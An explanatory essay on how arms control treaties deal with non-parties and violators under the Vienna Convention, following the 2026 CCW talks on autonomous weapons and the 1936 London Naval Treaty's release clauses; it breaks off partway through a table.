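# Changing arms control treaties when a state refuses to join or breaks the rules, and what this means for autonomous weapons

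## How treaties are changed, and what binds a state that refuses

Arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, bind only the states that accept them. Governments have concluded such treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, on landmines and on the size of navies, and many now want one on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They could add rules to the CCW or write a new treaty. Either way, the states that agree will have to decide what to do about any state that refuses.

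A state that builds or uses weapons banned by a treaty may be a *non-party* or a *violator*. A non-party has not accepted the treaty, so it can build and use the weapons openly without breaching it. A violator is a party that breaks a treaty it has accepted, perhaps in secret. Politicians have used "rogue state" loosely enough to cover both, but it is a political label with no legal meaning, and most of the law depends on the difference between the two.

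### Signature, ratification and entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty about treaties, contains the rules for both cases. It dates from May 1969 and came into force in January 1980. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) reproduces the official text. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, prepared the draft, and the commentary in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) gives the reasons behind most of the rules.

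The convention does not apply to treaties that predate it (Article 4), and some states, including the United States, have never ratified it. In those cases its rules apply only to the extent that they are also customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Much of the convention seems to be customary law. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018), an essay in a student law review, reports that the International Court of Justice described the rules on breach as in many respects a codification of existing custom.

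Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, a set of lectures for the Hague Academy of International Law, traces many of the convention's gaps to its drafters, who knew private law better than public law and thought of a treaty as a contract between states. That model fits a sale by one state to another much better than it fits a weapons ban, which works more like legislation. The mismatch is apparent in the convention's rules on amendment and breach.

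A treaty text goes through several stages before it binds any state. Negotiators first adopt it, which does not commit any state to its content. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule (Article 9). Representatives then sign the text. In arms control, a signature is usually subject to ratification, the formal act by which a state declares to the others that it consents to the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that has signed but not ratified is not yet a party, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join (Article 18). A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, which has the same effect as ratification.

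A treaty enters into force on the terms it sets, commonly after a certain number of states have ratified it. The Vienna Convention required thirty-five ratifications, which took more than ten years. If a treaty sets no such terms and the negotiators have agreed nothing else, it enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound (Vienna Convention, Article 24), so any one of them can block it.

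### What a treaty can do to a non-party

Very little binds a state that refuses to join a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", the convention's term for a non-party, without that state's consent. For an obligation, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create it and that the third state accept it expressly and in writing. The number of states that join a treaty banning autonomous weapons therefore makes no difference to the treaty obligations of a state that stays out.

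As an exception, a treaty rule can come to bind a non-party as customary law under Article 38. For a new weapon this route is slow and uncertain, because custom grows out of general practice, which includes the practice of the states that build the weapon. Unlike a duty that exists only in a treaty, a customary duty still binds a state that leaves the treaty, because Article 43 preserves any duty the state would have under international law anyway. If a treaty on autonomous weapons partly restated the customary rules on sparing civilians, those parts would describe duties that non-parties already have.

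### Amendment, and an example with 100 parties

When a violator finds a gap in a treaty, or a non-party fields something the drafters never imagined, the obvious step is to amend the text. Article 39 permits this by agreement between the parties, and Article 40 supplies default rules for multilateral treaties that have no amendment rules of their own (the CCW has an amendment article). Under Article 40, whoever proposes an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each has a right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. An amendment does not bind an existing party that declines it, and Klabbers remarks that Article 40 does little more than set out the position of such unwilling states.

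After an amendment, a treaty usually has some parties that have accepted both the old text and the new, and others that have accepted only the old. Under Article 30(4)(b), the old text applies between a state that has accepted both and a state that has accepted only the old one, because it is the text they have in common. Lawyers therefore have to work out the applicable rules for each pair of states.

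If 60 of a treaty's 100 parties ratify an amendment, the new text applies only between states that have both ratified it. The 100 parties form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and both states have ratified in 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 of them, or 36%. The old text still governs the other 3,180 pairs, made up of 60 × 40 = 2,400 in which only one state has ratified and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 in which neither has. It would take 71 ratifications to bring over half of the pairs under the new text. If a violator refuses to ratify, the old text still governs its relations with all 99 other parties, even if they all ratify and the new text governs 98% of the pairs.

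Under a weapons ban, the 60 states have taken on more than the count of pairs suggests. A state can cut a tariff for one partner and keep it for another, but it cannot scrap a weapon toward 59 states and keep it toward 40. Once it has destroyed its stock because of its promise to the 59, it no longer has the weapon in its dealings with the violator either. Rules on use in battle are closer to the contract model, since an army could in principle follow them against one enemy and not another.

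States that join later gradually increase the share of relations governed by the amended text. Under Article 40(5), unless it declares otherwise, a state that joins after the amendment is in force is treated as a party to the amended treaty, and to the old text in its relations with states that refused the change. A 101st member in the example would add 60 pairs under the new text and 40 under the old. The International Law Commission chose this rule because it brings the largest number of states into relations with one another. The Commission had also considered barring a state that helped draw up an amendment from objecting when others brought it into force among themselves. It dropped the idea in 1966 because it expected such objections to be very unusual and thought an absolute rule might go too far.

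Drafters can write a different rule into the treaty from the start. The International Law Commission cited two transport agreements that do so. Under the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, an amendment adopted by two-thirds of a conference comes into force for every party except those that declare that they do not adopt it, so silence counts as acceptance. Under a convention on goods crossing frontiers by rail, amendments come into force for all parties unless at least one-third object, so a state that objects is still bound if too few others do. Both rules rest on consent, because each state accepts the procedure when it joins, but it does so before it knows what the amendments will be.

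### Side agreements under Article 41

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention also lets two or more parties change a treaty among themselves, without offering the change to everyone, if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for such a change nor prohibits it, they may still make it if it leaves the other parties' rights and obligations unchanged and does not concern a provision that parties cannot depart from without defeating the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must generally notify the other parties before they conclude the agreement. The International Law Commission expected this notice to come once talks reached a mature stage, so that the others had a chance to react.

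The International Law Commission trusted side agreements less than amendments, and its example of a forbidden one is an agreement among some parties to modify the substantive provisions of a disarmament treaty. The wording of Article 41 is narrower than this example, which, read literally, would rule out almost any use of the article for weapons treaties. The article concerns "derogation", which means a departure from a rule, and the natural case is a few parties excusing one another from the treaty's limits. Two neighbours that allowed each other to deploy prohibited autonomous weapons would plainly violate it. The objection is much weaker if they promised each other a total ban under a treaty that only restricted use, because this would take nothing from the other parties and would serve the treaty's purpose. However, a side agreement cannot bind a state that has not joined it, and a violator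 has little reason to join.

### Breach by a party: Article 60

A party that discovers a violation may want to be released from its own obligations, which is quicker than negotiating an amendment or side agreement. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this only after a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The International Law Commission replaced "fundamental", the word in an earlier draft, with "material" so that breaches of secondary provisions could count if those provisions were a major reason a party joined. A duty to admit inspectors would probably qualify.

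Even a serious breach does not end a treaty by itself, and the violator remains bound by all its obligations. The breach gives the other parties options that depend on which of them is acting.

| Who acts | Condition | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties together | They agree unanimously | Suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, toward the violator alone or among all the parties |
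| A party that the breach specially affects | The special effect | Suspend the treaty in whole or in part between itself and the violator |
| Any party except the violator | The treaty is of such a character that a material breach "radically changes the position of every party" | Suspend the treaty in whole or in part with respect to itself, toward all the parties |

Terminating the treaty toward the violator requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties, so in a treaty with 100 parties, one ally of the violator can block the other 98. Chatinakrob cites the legal scholars Bruno Simma and Christian Tams for the view that unofficial assent can be enough, which makes unanimity slightly easier to reach. A party acting alone can only suspend the treaty, which halts it temporarily. During the suspension, the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct a return to the treaty (Article 72).

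The "radically changes" test in Article 60(2)(c) exists because of disarmament treaties. Governments had pointed out a flaw in the draft, which the International Law Commission described in its commentary. If states A, B and C have all given up a weapon and C secretly builds it, a right for B to suspend the treaty toward C alone would be worthless, because B could not rearm against C without breaking its promise to A. The commission therefore allowed any party to such a treaty to suspend it toward everyone without first asking the rest. The drawback is that each party that uses this right gives the others a reason to use it too.

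The final wording is a little more cautious than the commission's draft, which would have let any other party "suspend" the treaty. A British amendment of 7 May 1969, printed in the United Nations' *Proposals and Amendments submitted to the Plenary Conference*, replaced this with a right to "invoke the breach as a ground for suspending" it. The commission had already used that formula for treaties between two states. It explained that a party may raise the breach as a reason, and that if the accused state disputes it, the two must try to settle the disagreement peacefully.

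It is debatable whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would pass the test. The answer depends more on the kind of treaty than on the size of a particular breach. If the treaty covered weapons that could decide a war between major powers, a breach would affect every party's security. If it covered short-range systems, a violator in one region would hardly alter the position of a state on another continent, and a treaty with a hundred members would include many such states. A party must also act within a reasonable time, because if it knows of the breach and carries on as if the treaty were in full operation, it can lose the right to invoke the breach (Article 45).

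Article 60 gives a state no ground to suspend or leave a treaty because of what a non-party does. It requires a material breach by one of the parties, and Article 2 defines a party as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that Russia's use of mines is not a material breach of the landmine ban, because Russia never joined it. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* reaches the same conclusion. The result is strange in military terms, because a swarm of autonomous drones is equally dangerous whether a non-party or a violator launches it, yet only the violator's conduct can release the other parties under Article 60. Unless the treaty has a clause that covers a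 non-party's arsenal, the law treats that arsenal as a risk each party accepted when it joined.

### Changed circumstances and the duty to give notice

A party that cannot point to a breach may invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. It must show that the change was fundamental, that the parties did not foresee it, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state whose own breach caused the change cannot rely on the article. The International Law Commission deliberately kept the rule narrow because circumstances are always changing and any government can claim that a treaty no longer fits the circumstances. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has found the conditions met since the Vienna Convention entered into force.

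Parties to a ban on autonomous weapons would have difficulty showing that they had not foreseen a change. Kolb points out that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, which is easier to satisfy than a test of whether they could have foreseen it. But if large military powers openly stay out when the treaty opens for signature, its members can hardly argue later that they did not expect those powers to build the weapons. An unpredicted technical leap would make a better case, but it would still have to transform the obligations themselves, and making them more dangerous to keep may not be enough.

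Whichever ground a party chooses, Article 65 requires it to notify the others of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If any party objects, the states concerned must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any party to the dispute can take it to a five-member conciliation commission. The commission has a further twelve months to issue its report, which is not binding. The procedure can therefore last more than two years and end without a decision, even when an army is already facing the weapon. Article 65(5) softens this somewhat, because a state that gave no notice beforehand may still raise its ground in reply when another party demands performance or alleges a violation.

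States outside the Vienna Convention cannot ignore notice either. The International Court of Justice has held that Article 65 at least generally reflects customary law, as Chatinakrob notes. Kolb, however, reads the custom as requiring states to consult, but not to follow the convention's stricter procedure.

### Would a ban on autonomous weapons fall under Article 60(5)?

Article 60(5) could take away the right to suspend a treaty, even against a proven violator. It exempts provisions on protecting people in treaties "of a humanitarian character" from the rules on material breach, in particular any provisions that forbid reprisals against the people those treaties protect. Switzerland proposed the paragraph on 9 May 1969, two days after the British amendment on suspension. The paragraph is meant to keep individuals from losing their protection because a government broke the treaty. For example,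 a state at war may not kill the prisoners it holds, even if its enemy has killed prisoners.

The convention does not define "humanitarian character", and lawyers disagree about whether weapons treaties have it. Those who think they do can point to how such treaties have changed. *Ending Civilian Suffering* presents the 1997 landmine ban as a break with earlier disarmament agreements in both purpose and provisions, and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions as proof that the landmine ban was not an exception. Chatinakrob classes the biological, chemical and landmine conventions as mixed agreements, which both serve states' interests and protect people. Chatinakrob concludes that at least the landmine ban has a humanitarian character, since its preamble refers to ending the suffering and casualties that mines cause. Practice Source also applies the convention's humanitarian exception to the landmine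 ban, while Kolb writes only that the exception would "probably" prevent suspension.

A ban on autonomous weapons could fit the same pattern. If states adopted it because a machine cannot reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, suspending it would endanger civilians who had no part in the breach, which is what the Swiss proposal was meant to prevent. The argument would be stronger for a protocol to the CCW, since the CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

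The history of Article 60 supports the opposite view. The drafters wrote the right of general suspension with disarmament treaties in mind, and Simma and Tams, whom Chatinakrob cites, count treaties against the use of particular weapons among those it covers. If every weapons ban with a humane preamble fell under Article 60(5), that right would no longer apply to many of the treaties it was written for. Switzerland's own examples included no weapons treaty, only the Geneva Conventions on the victims of war, the agreements on refugees, slavery and genocide, and human rights in general. Although Kolb thinks the exception would probably apply, he calls the landmine ban primarily a disarmament treaty and only partly humanitarian law.

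At the Vienna conference, Tanzania objected that a state might feel encouraged to violate a humanitarian treaty if it knew the others would go on applying the treaty to its nationals. Chatinakrob rejects this because the paragraph exists to keep the remaining parties to their obligations when another party breaches the treaty. That answer is convincing for prisoners, because mistreating them seldom wins a war. It is weaker for a weapon that gives its user an advantage in battle, because the violator then gains from the other side's restraint.

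Article 60(5) is probably best read as covering some parts of a treaty and not others, because it refers to provisions rather than whole treaties. A rule against using autonomous weapons to attack people relates closely to the protection of the human person. Limits on production, stockpiles or transfers, and duties to report, relate to it less directly. On that reading, a party facing a violator could lawfully start building the weapons again but could not lawfully use them. Being free to build them would have some value as a deterrent but little once fighting had begun.

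Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can avoid the uncertainty by stating which provisions a party may suspend after a breach and which it may not. They can do this because Article 60(5) sets aside only the convention's general rules on breach, in paragraphs 1 to 3, and Article 60(4) preserves any rules on breach in the treaty itself.

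## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

States have not yet begun drafting such provisions. The 128 parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. The group works by consensus, so it can adopt a text only if no state formally objects. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties gave the group two more years to write an agreement but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

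### The elements of September 2026

The group had spent the previous three years on a narrower task. Its 2023 mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an instrument can be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines, so states that opposed a treaty could take part without giving up their position. The group met formally for thirty days over the three years. From its second session in 2024, it worked on a draft written and repeatedly revised by its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. It adopted the final version on 4 September 2026.

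In den Bosch presented the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirm that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to such systems. They require control and human judgment to ensure that users comply with that law. They also list measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life and to keep people accountable for its use. Panama pointed out at the meeting that the elements are not binding.

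Reaching consensus weakened the text. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the final version no longer mentioned the predictability, reliability and traceability of the weapons. Ireland also regretted that it did not require a new legal review after a system has been modified. Brazil complained that the language on prohibitions had become vaguer and no longer mentioned the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

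Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, names the United States and Russia. Løvold writes for a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, but his account is consistent with a Reuters report from the last day of the session. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that the two countries' opposition might prevent any agreement.

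### The arguments for and against negotiations

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the experts negotiate a protocol over twenty-five days in 2027 and deliver a draft the same year. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and used the September elements as its starting point.

Most of the seven had explained their reasons at the preparatory meeting. Austria feared that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way, and it doubted that more discussion would settle what the experts had left open. Mexico argued that the remaining disagreements had at least shown which matters needed rules. Panama said that if the parties only wanted to repeat the same discussions, they should meet for no more than five days.

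The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, took the same side. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. It criticised the elements for mostly recalling general principles and giving little guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons. It wanted negotiators to settle the open issues and saw no reason to delay negotiations because of them.

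Russia told the same meeting that existing humanitarian law fully covers these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war causes. It accepts that humans must keep control, but thinks each state should decide how.

The United States was more positive about the process. It praised the elements and asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meetings and specialised subgroups, to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. It also suggested that states voluntarily share information on their practice. Israel gave few reasons, but it called the CCW the right forum and stressed that the elements did not prejudge the legal nature of any result.

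All of these states accept that humanitarian law applies and that human judgment matters, so the dispute is about who decides what the law requires of a particular weapon. Russia's position makes some sense where the law is already clear, because a second ban on deliberately attacking civilians would add little. It is much weaker on human control, since if each state chooses its own form of control, almost any arrangement can pass as compliance, and other states have no agreed standard for calling it a violation.

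Several states took positions in between. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a different mandate if consensus required it. Norway and Switzerland wanted binding rules and were open to combining them with non-binding ones. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies. China committed itself to very little by calling for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

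### The October resolution

States voted on these positions on 29 October 2026 in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted for a resolution asking the CCW parties to move on to negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Nine states abstained, and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among them.

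The resolution was a recommendation, and a state could vote for "an instrument" without wanting a treaty. Other counts of support are lower because they measure something more specific. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states that favour a legally binding instrument and just over 70, including 66 CCW parties, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. They said so before the final session, when the text was still stronger.

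### The November mandate

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a compromise proposal from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair its committee on new protocols. He had suggested fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, ending in a draft protocol.

On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The agenda also required consensus, so the conference could not adopt it, and delegates spent much of the week in private, informal talks. Løvold (2026) follows the text through those talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

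| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
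| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The conference adopted the last version early on Saturday 21 November. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the experts are to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from fulfilling its purpose of reviewing how the convention and its existing protocols were working.

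The new mandate is a modest advance on the 2023 one, because the experts must now produce an instrument and not only elements of one. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably did not merit the hours spent on it, since diplomats who draft an agreement that everyone must accept are negotiating under either word. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because those words would have committed the parties to some content. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the president of the conference, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, nevertheless expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

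Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Both can be right, because the mandate leaves a protocol possible, but any opponent can still block it when the experts agree on the text, when they recommend its legal form, or when the parties decide whether to adopt it.

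### Who blocked what

Accounts of the last night agree about Russia's role but differ about that of the United States. Løvold writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible for the result. The campaigners whom the Associated Press interviewed did too, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

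According to a Guardian report, retold in Romanian in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. In Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a diplomat quoted by the news agency AFP also said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, took a different view in the same article, saying "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries were behind Russia. Thöni spoke of "some delegations" in the plural.

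The accounts are compatible because, under consensus, one objection is enough to block a proposal. The United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier, and Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) lists it with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. But once Russia had objected, no other opponent needed to, and a government that disliked the proposal could cooperate in the talks without any risk that it would pass. The evidence therefore supports saying that Russia blocked the negotiating mandate and that the United States opposed binding rules, but it does not show what the United States would have done if Russia had given way.

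The Guardian also counted Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. This seems to conflict with a United Nations (2025) working paper submitted on behalf of more than forty states, including France and Germany. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the joint statement behind the working paper said those states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. But a government can want negotiations and still hope they end in something short of a treaty.

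### What Article 8 requires

News reports often describe consensus as a requirement of the convention, but the convention's article on changes does not contain the word. ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004) prints the full text. Under Article 8(2), a new protocol on a category of weapons that the existing ones do not cover can come about as follows:

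1. Any party sends a proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who is the convention's depositary, the official who keeps the treaty and handles formal notices about it.
2. The Secretary-General notifies all the parties and asks whether they want a conference.
3. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene one and invite all states, including non-parties.
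4. The conference may agree on a protocol, which it adopts "in the same manner as this Convention".
5. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

In its August paper, the Stop Killer Robots coalition recommended this procedural option in case the review conference could not agree on a mandate, and Panama raised it at the preparatory meeting in September. The option is attractive because no single state can prevent the conference from taking place.

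The coalition puts the required majority at 65, just over half of the 128 parties. On that reading, the minimum of eighteen has had no effect since the convention reached 34 parties, because a majority of 34 is already eighteen. The wording might also allow a majority of only the parties that reply, in which case the minimum would still matter. The stricter reading is safer to plan for, and the 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate would exceed its threshold by one. Some of them might hesitate to bring about a conference that Russia and the United States had opposed. South Africa, for instance, wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the subject outside the CCW, and it could see an Article 8 conference as either inside or outside the CCW.

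Amendments follow a different rule, under which only the states bound by a protocol may adopt changes to it. A state that refused to join a protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore not block later amendments, although it could have taken full part in writing the original.

### Whether a vote is legally possible

The consensus rule comes from outside Article 8. According to a United Nations report, the group of experts at its 2018 session confirmed the rules of procedure of the 2016 Fifth Review Conference. Later sessions have worked by consensus. The parties have also written "by consensus" into the mandates of 2023 and 2026, so changing the rules of procedure would not by itself free the group from the requirement. Løvold describes consensus as a decision-making practice of the convention, which is probably the most accurate description.

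A conference under Article 8(2) would be a new body and need its own rules. The strongest legal argument against a vote there is that new protocols must be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. More than forty years of practice support reading the phrase as requiring consensus. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on its meaning.

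But "manner" may refer only to the general procedure, in which a conference of states adopts a text and each state then decides whether to accept it. The drafters of Article 8 specified a majority for calling a conference, and they could have explicitly required consensus for adopting a text. If Article 8 sets no voting rule, the Vienna Convention's ordinary rule for conferences applies, and two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text. If all 193 UN members voted, adoption would take 129 votes, and Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of binding rules.

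A vote is therefore legally possible, but it could be challenged. States would first argue over the conference's rules of procedure, and those that objected to voting could walk out or deny that the result was a valid CCW protocol. States that had consented to the text would very likely still be bound to one another by it, as with any treaty, even if lawyers disagreed about whether it belonged to the CCW.

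### The argument over consensus

Even a protocol adopted by consensus would bind only the states that accepted it. Under Article 4, a state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols, and any others are optional. Russia could have let the other parties negotiate and adopt a protocol, then declined to join it, without changing its own legal obligations.

A state that opposes a protocol still has reasons to block it. Other governments and the public can use the protocol to judge a state that stays out, and over time it can contribute to customary law, which may bind states that never joined. India's worry about stigma suggests that states take such judgment seriously. Russia also told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive. This position is unsurprising, since Russia has a veto in the Geneva talks.

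Supporters of consensus point out that the CCW includes the major military powers. Its preamble emphasises that all states should join, "especially the militarily significant States". India, Japan and South Korea all defended the forum on these grounds in September. Singapore, which made the fullest case, shared the wish for binding rules but thought a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and operate these weapons.

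The argument is persuasive because a ban that covers only states without the weapons changes little on the battlefield. But it depends on states later accepting the text they helped write, which consensus does not ensure. After the parties strengthened the landmine protocol in 1996, the original version remained in force for some states that had not accepted the new one.

It has also become hard to agree new protocols by consensus. The most recent, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. At the 2006 review conference, Austria regretted that five years of work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had produced no protocol, according to a United Nations summary record. This drawback might be acceptable if the consensus rule brought Russia and the United States closer to accepting limits, but in October 2026 both voted against even starting negotiations. Those who think the drawback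 is too great, Løvold among them, want states to take the subject to another forum. Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as one possibility before the conference began.

### War with a state outside the protocol

Under Article 7(1) of the CCW, states that have accepted a protocol remain bound by it "in their mutual relations" even if another state fighting in the war has not accepted it. Older treaties, such as the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, applied only if every state in the war was a party, so a single non-party released all the others from their obligations.

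Suppose state A is fighting an alliance of B and C, and A and B have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons but C has not. A and B must still observe the protocol toward each other. The protocol does not apply between A and C, but the general law of war does, including the rules that protect civilians. If C accepts and applies the protocol during the war and notifies the depositary, Article 7(2) binds A toward C as well.

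The distinction may be hard to apply to autonomous weapons. If the soldiers of B and C fight side by side, a weapon that selects its own targets would have to tell them apart. If it could not, A would have to hold back against both or risk breaking its promise to B, so the protocol could unintentionally protect C's troops as well.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not release a party from a treaty when a non-party uses a weapon that the treaty restricts. Article 7(1) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons partly solves this, because a party does not have to follow a protocol's restrictions against an enemy that has not joined it. This makes joining less risky, but how much depends on what the protocol restricts. A party that had promised only to limit its use of autonomous weapons could keep some for a war against a non-party. If the protocol also banned production and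 possession, a party that complied would have none to use.

### Leaving the convention

A party may leave the CCW, or any of its protocols, by notifying the depositary under Article 9, and need not give a reason. The withdrawal takes effect after one year and does not change the remaining parties' obligations to each other. A state that leaves the convention also leaves all the protocols it had accepted.

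If the departing state is in an armed conflict or under occupation when the one-year period ends, it stays bound until the conflict or occupation is over, and in any case until the final release and return of the people whom humanitarian law protects, such as prisoners of war. For example, a state that gives notice in March 2029 and is at war in March 2030 remains bound by the protocol throughout that war, even if the fighting began only a week before the year ended.

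Because Article 7(1) frees a party to act against an enemy outside the protocol, the extension matters mainly in wars between parties. Under it, a state cannot join in peacetime, benefit from its neighbours' restraint, and then leave when it wants to use the weapons against them. The extension also constrains a state whose enemy has accepted the protocol but is secretly violating it. To be released from the protocol, that state would have to rely on the rules on material breach or have given notice of withdrawal at least a year before the war, which would have alerted its neighbour to its fears.

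## The 1936 London Naval Treaty and its escalator clause

A treaty can include its own clause for cases where a non-party arms itself, although the Vienna Convention does not release a party for that reason. Britain, France and the United States put several such clauses into the naval treaty they signed in London on 25 March 1936, because Japan, the world's third-largest naval power, had refused to join. Two years later they used the main one, the escalator clause, without proof that Japan had built anything larger than the treaty allowed.

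### Limits without Japan

The Washington treaty of 1922 had limited the size of battleships and the total tonnage that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could each own. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. A treaty signed in London in 1930 added limits on smaller ships. Both treaties were due to expire at the end of 1936, and a conference to replace them opened in London in December 1935.

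Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same total tonnage for the leading navies, and left the conference on 15 January 1936 when it could not get one. American officials disagreed about its motives. According to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, a senator believed Japan had left to start a naval race, the head of the American delegation rejected that view, and the department's Far Eastern division then disputed the delegation head's analysis.

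Naval negotiators distinguished between quantitative limits, on the number of ships a state had, and qualitative limits, on each ship's size and guns. Japan would not accept qualitative limits alone. It argued that states would make up for smaller ships by building more of them, which would have given Britain and the United States the advantage because they had far more money and shipyards. Without Japan, the other powers could not agree on quantitative limits, so their treaty had only qualitative ones.

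The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships and other capital ships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. It limited aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and give the others the main details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942. Italy did not sign, largely because of the dispute over its invasion of Ethiopia.

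### The release clauses

Five provisions allowed the parties to exceed the limits or change their plans.

| Article | Trigger | What a party could do |
|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | A party to the Washington treaty had not agreed to the 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Mount guns of up to 16 inches |
| 6(2) | In a party's opinion, another state's cruiser building materially affected its security | Build larger cruisers, up to 10,000 tons, after notifying the others |
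| 24 | A party was at war and considered its naval defence materially affected | Suspend any or all of its obligations, with prompt notice |
| 25 | A non-party authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine over the limits | Exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, after notice, consultation and three months |
| 26 | In a party's opinion, some other change of circumstances materially affected its security | Depart from its announced building programme for the current year, after the same procedure |

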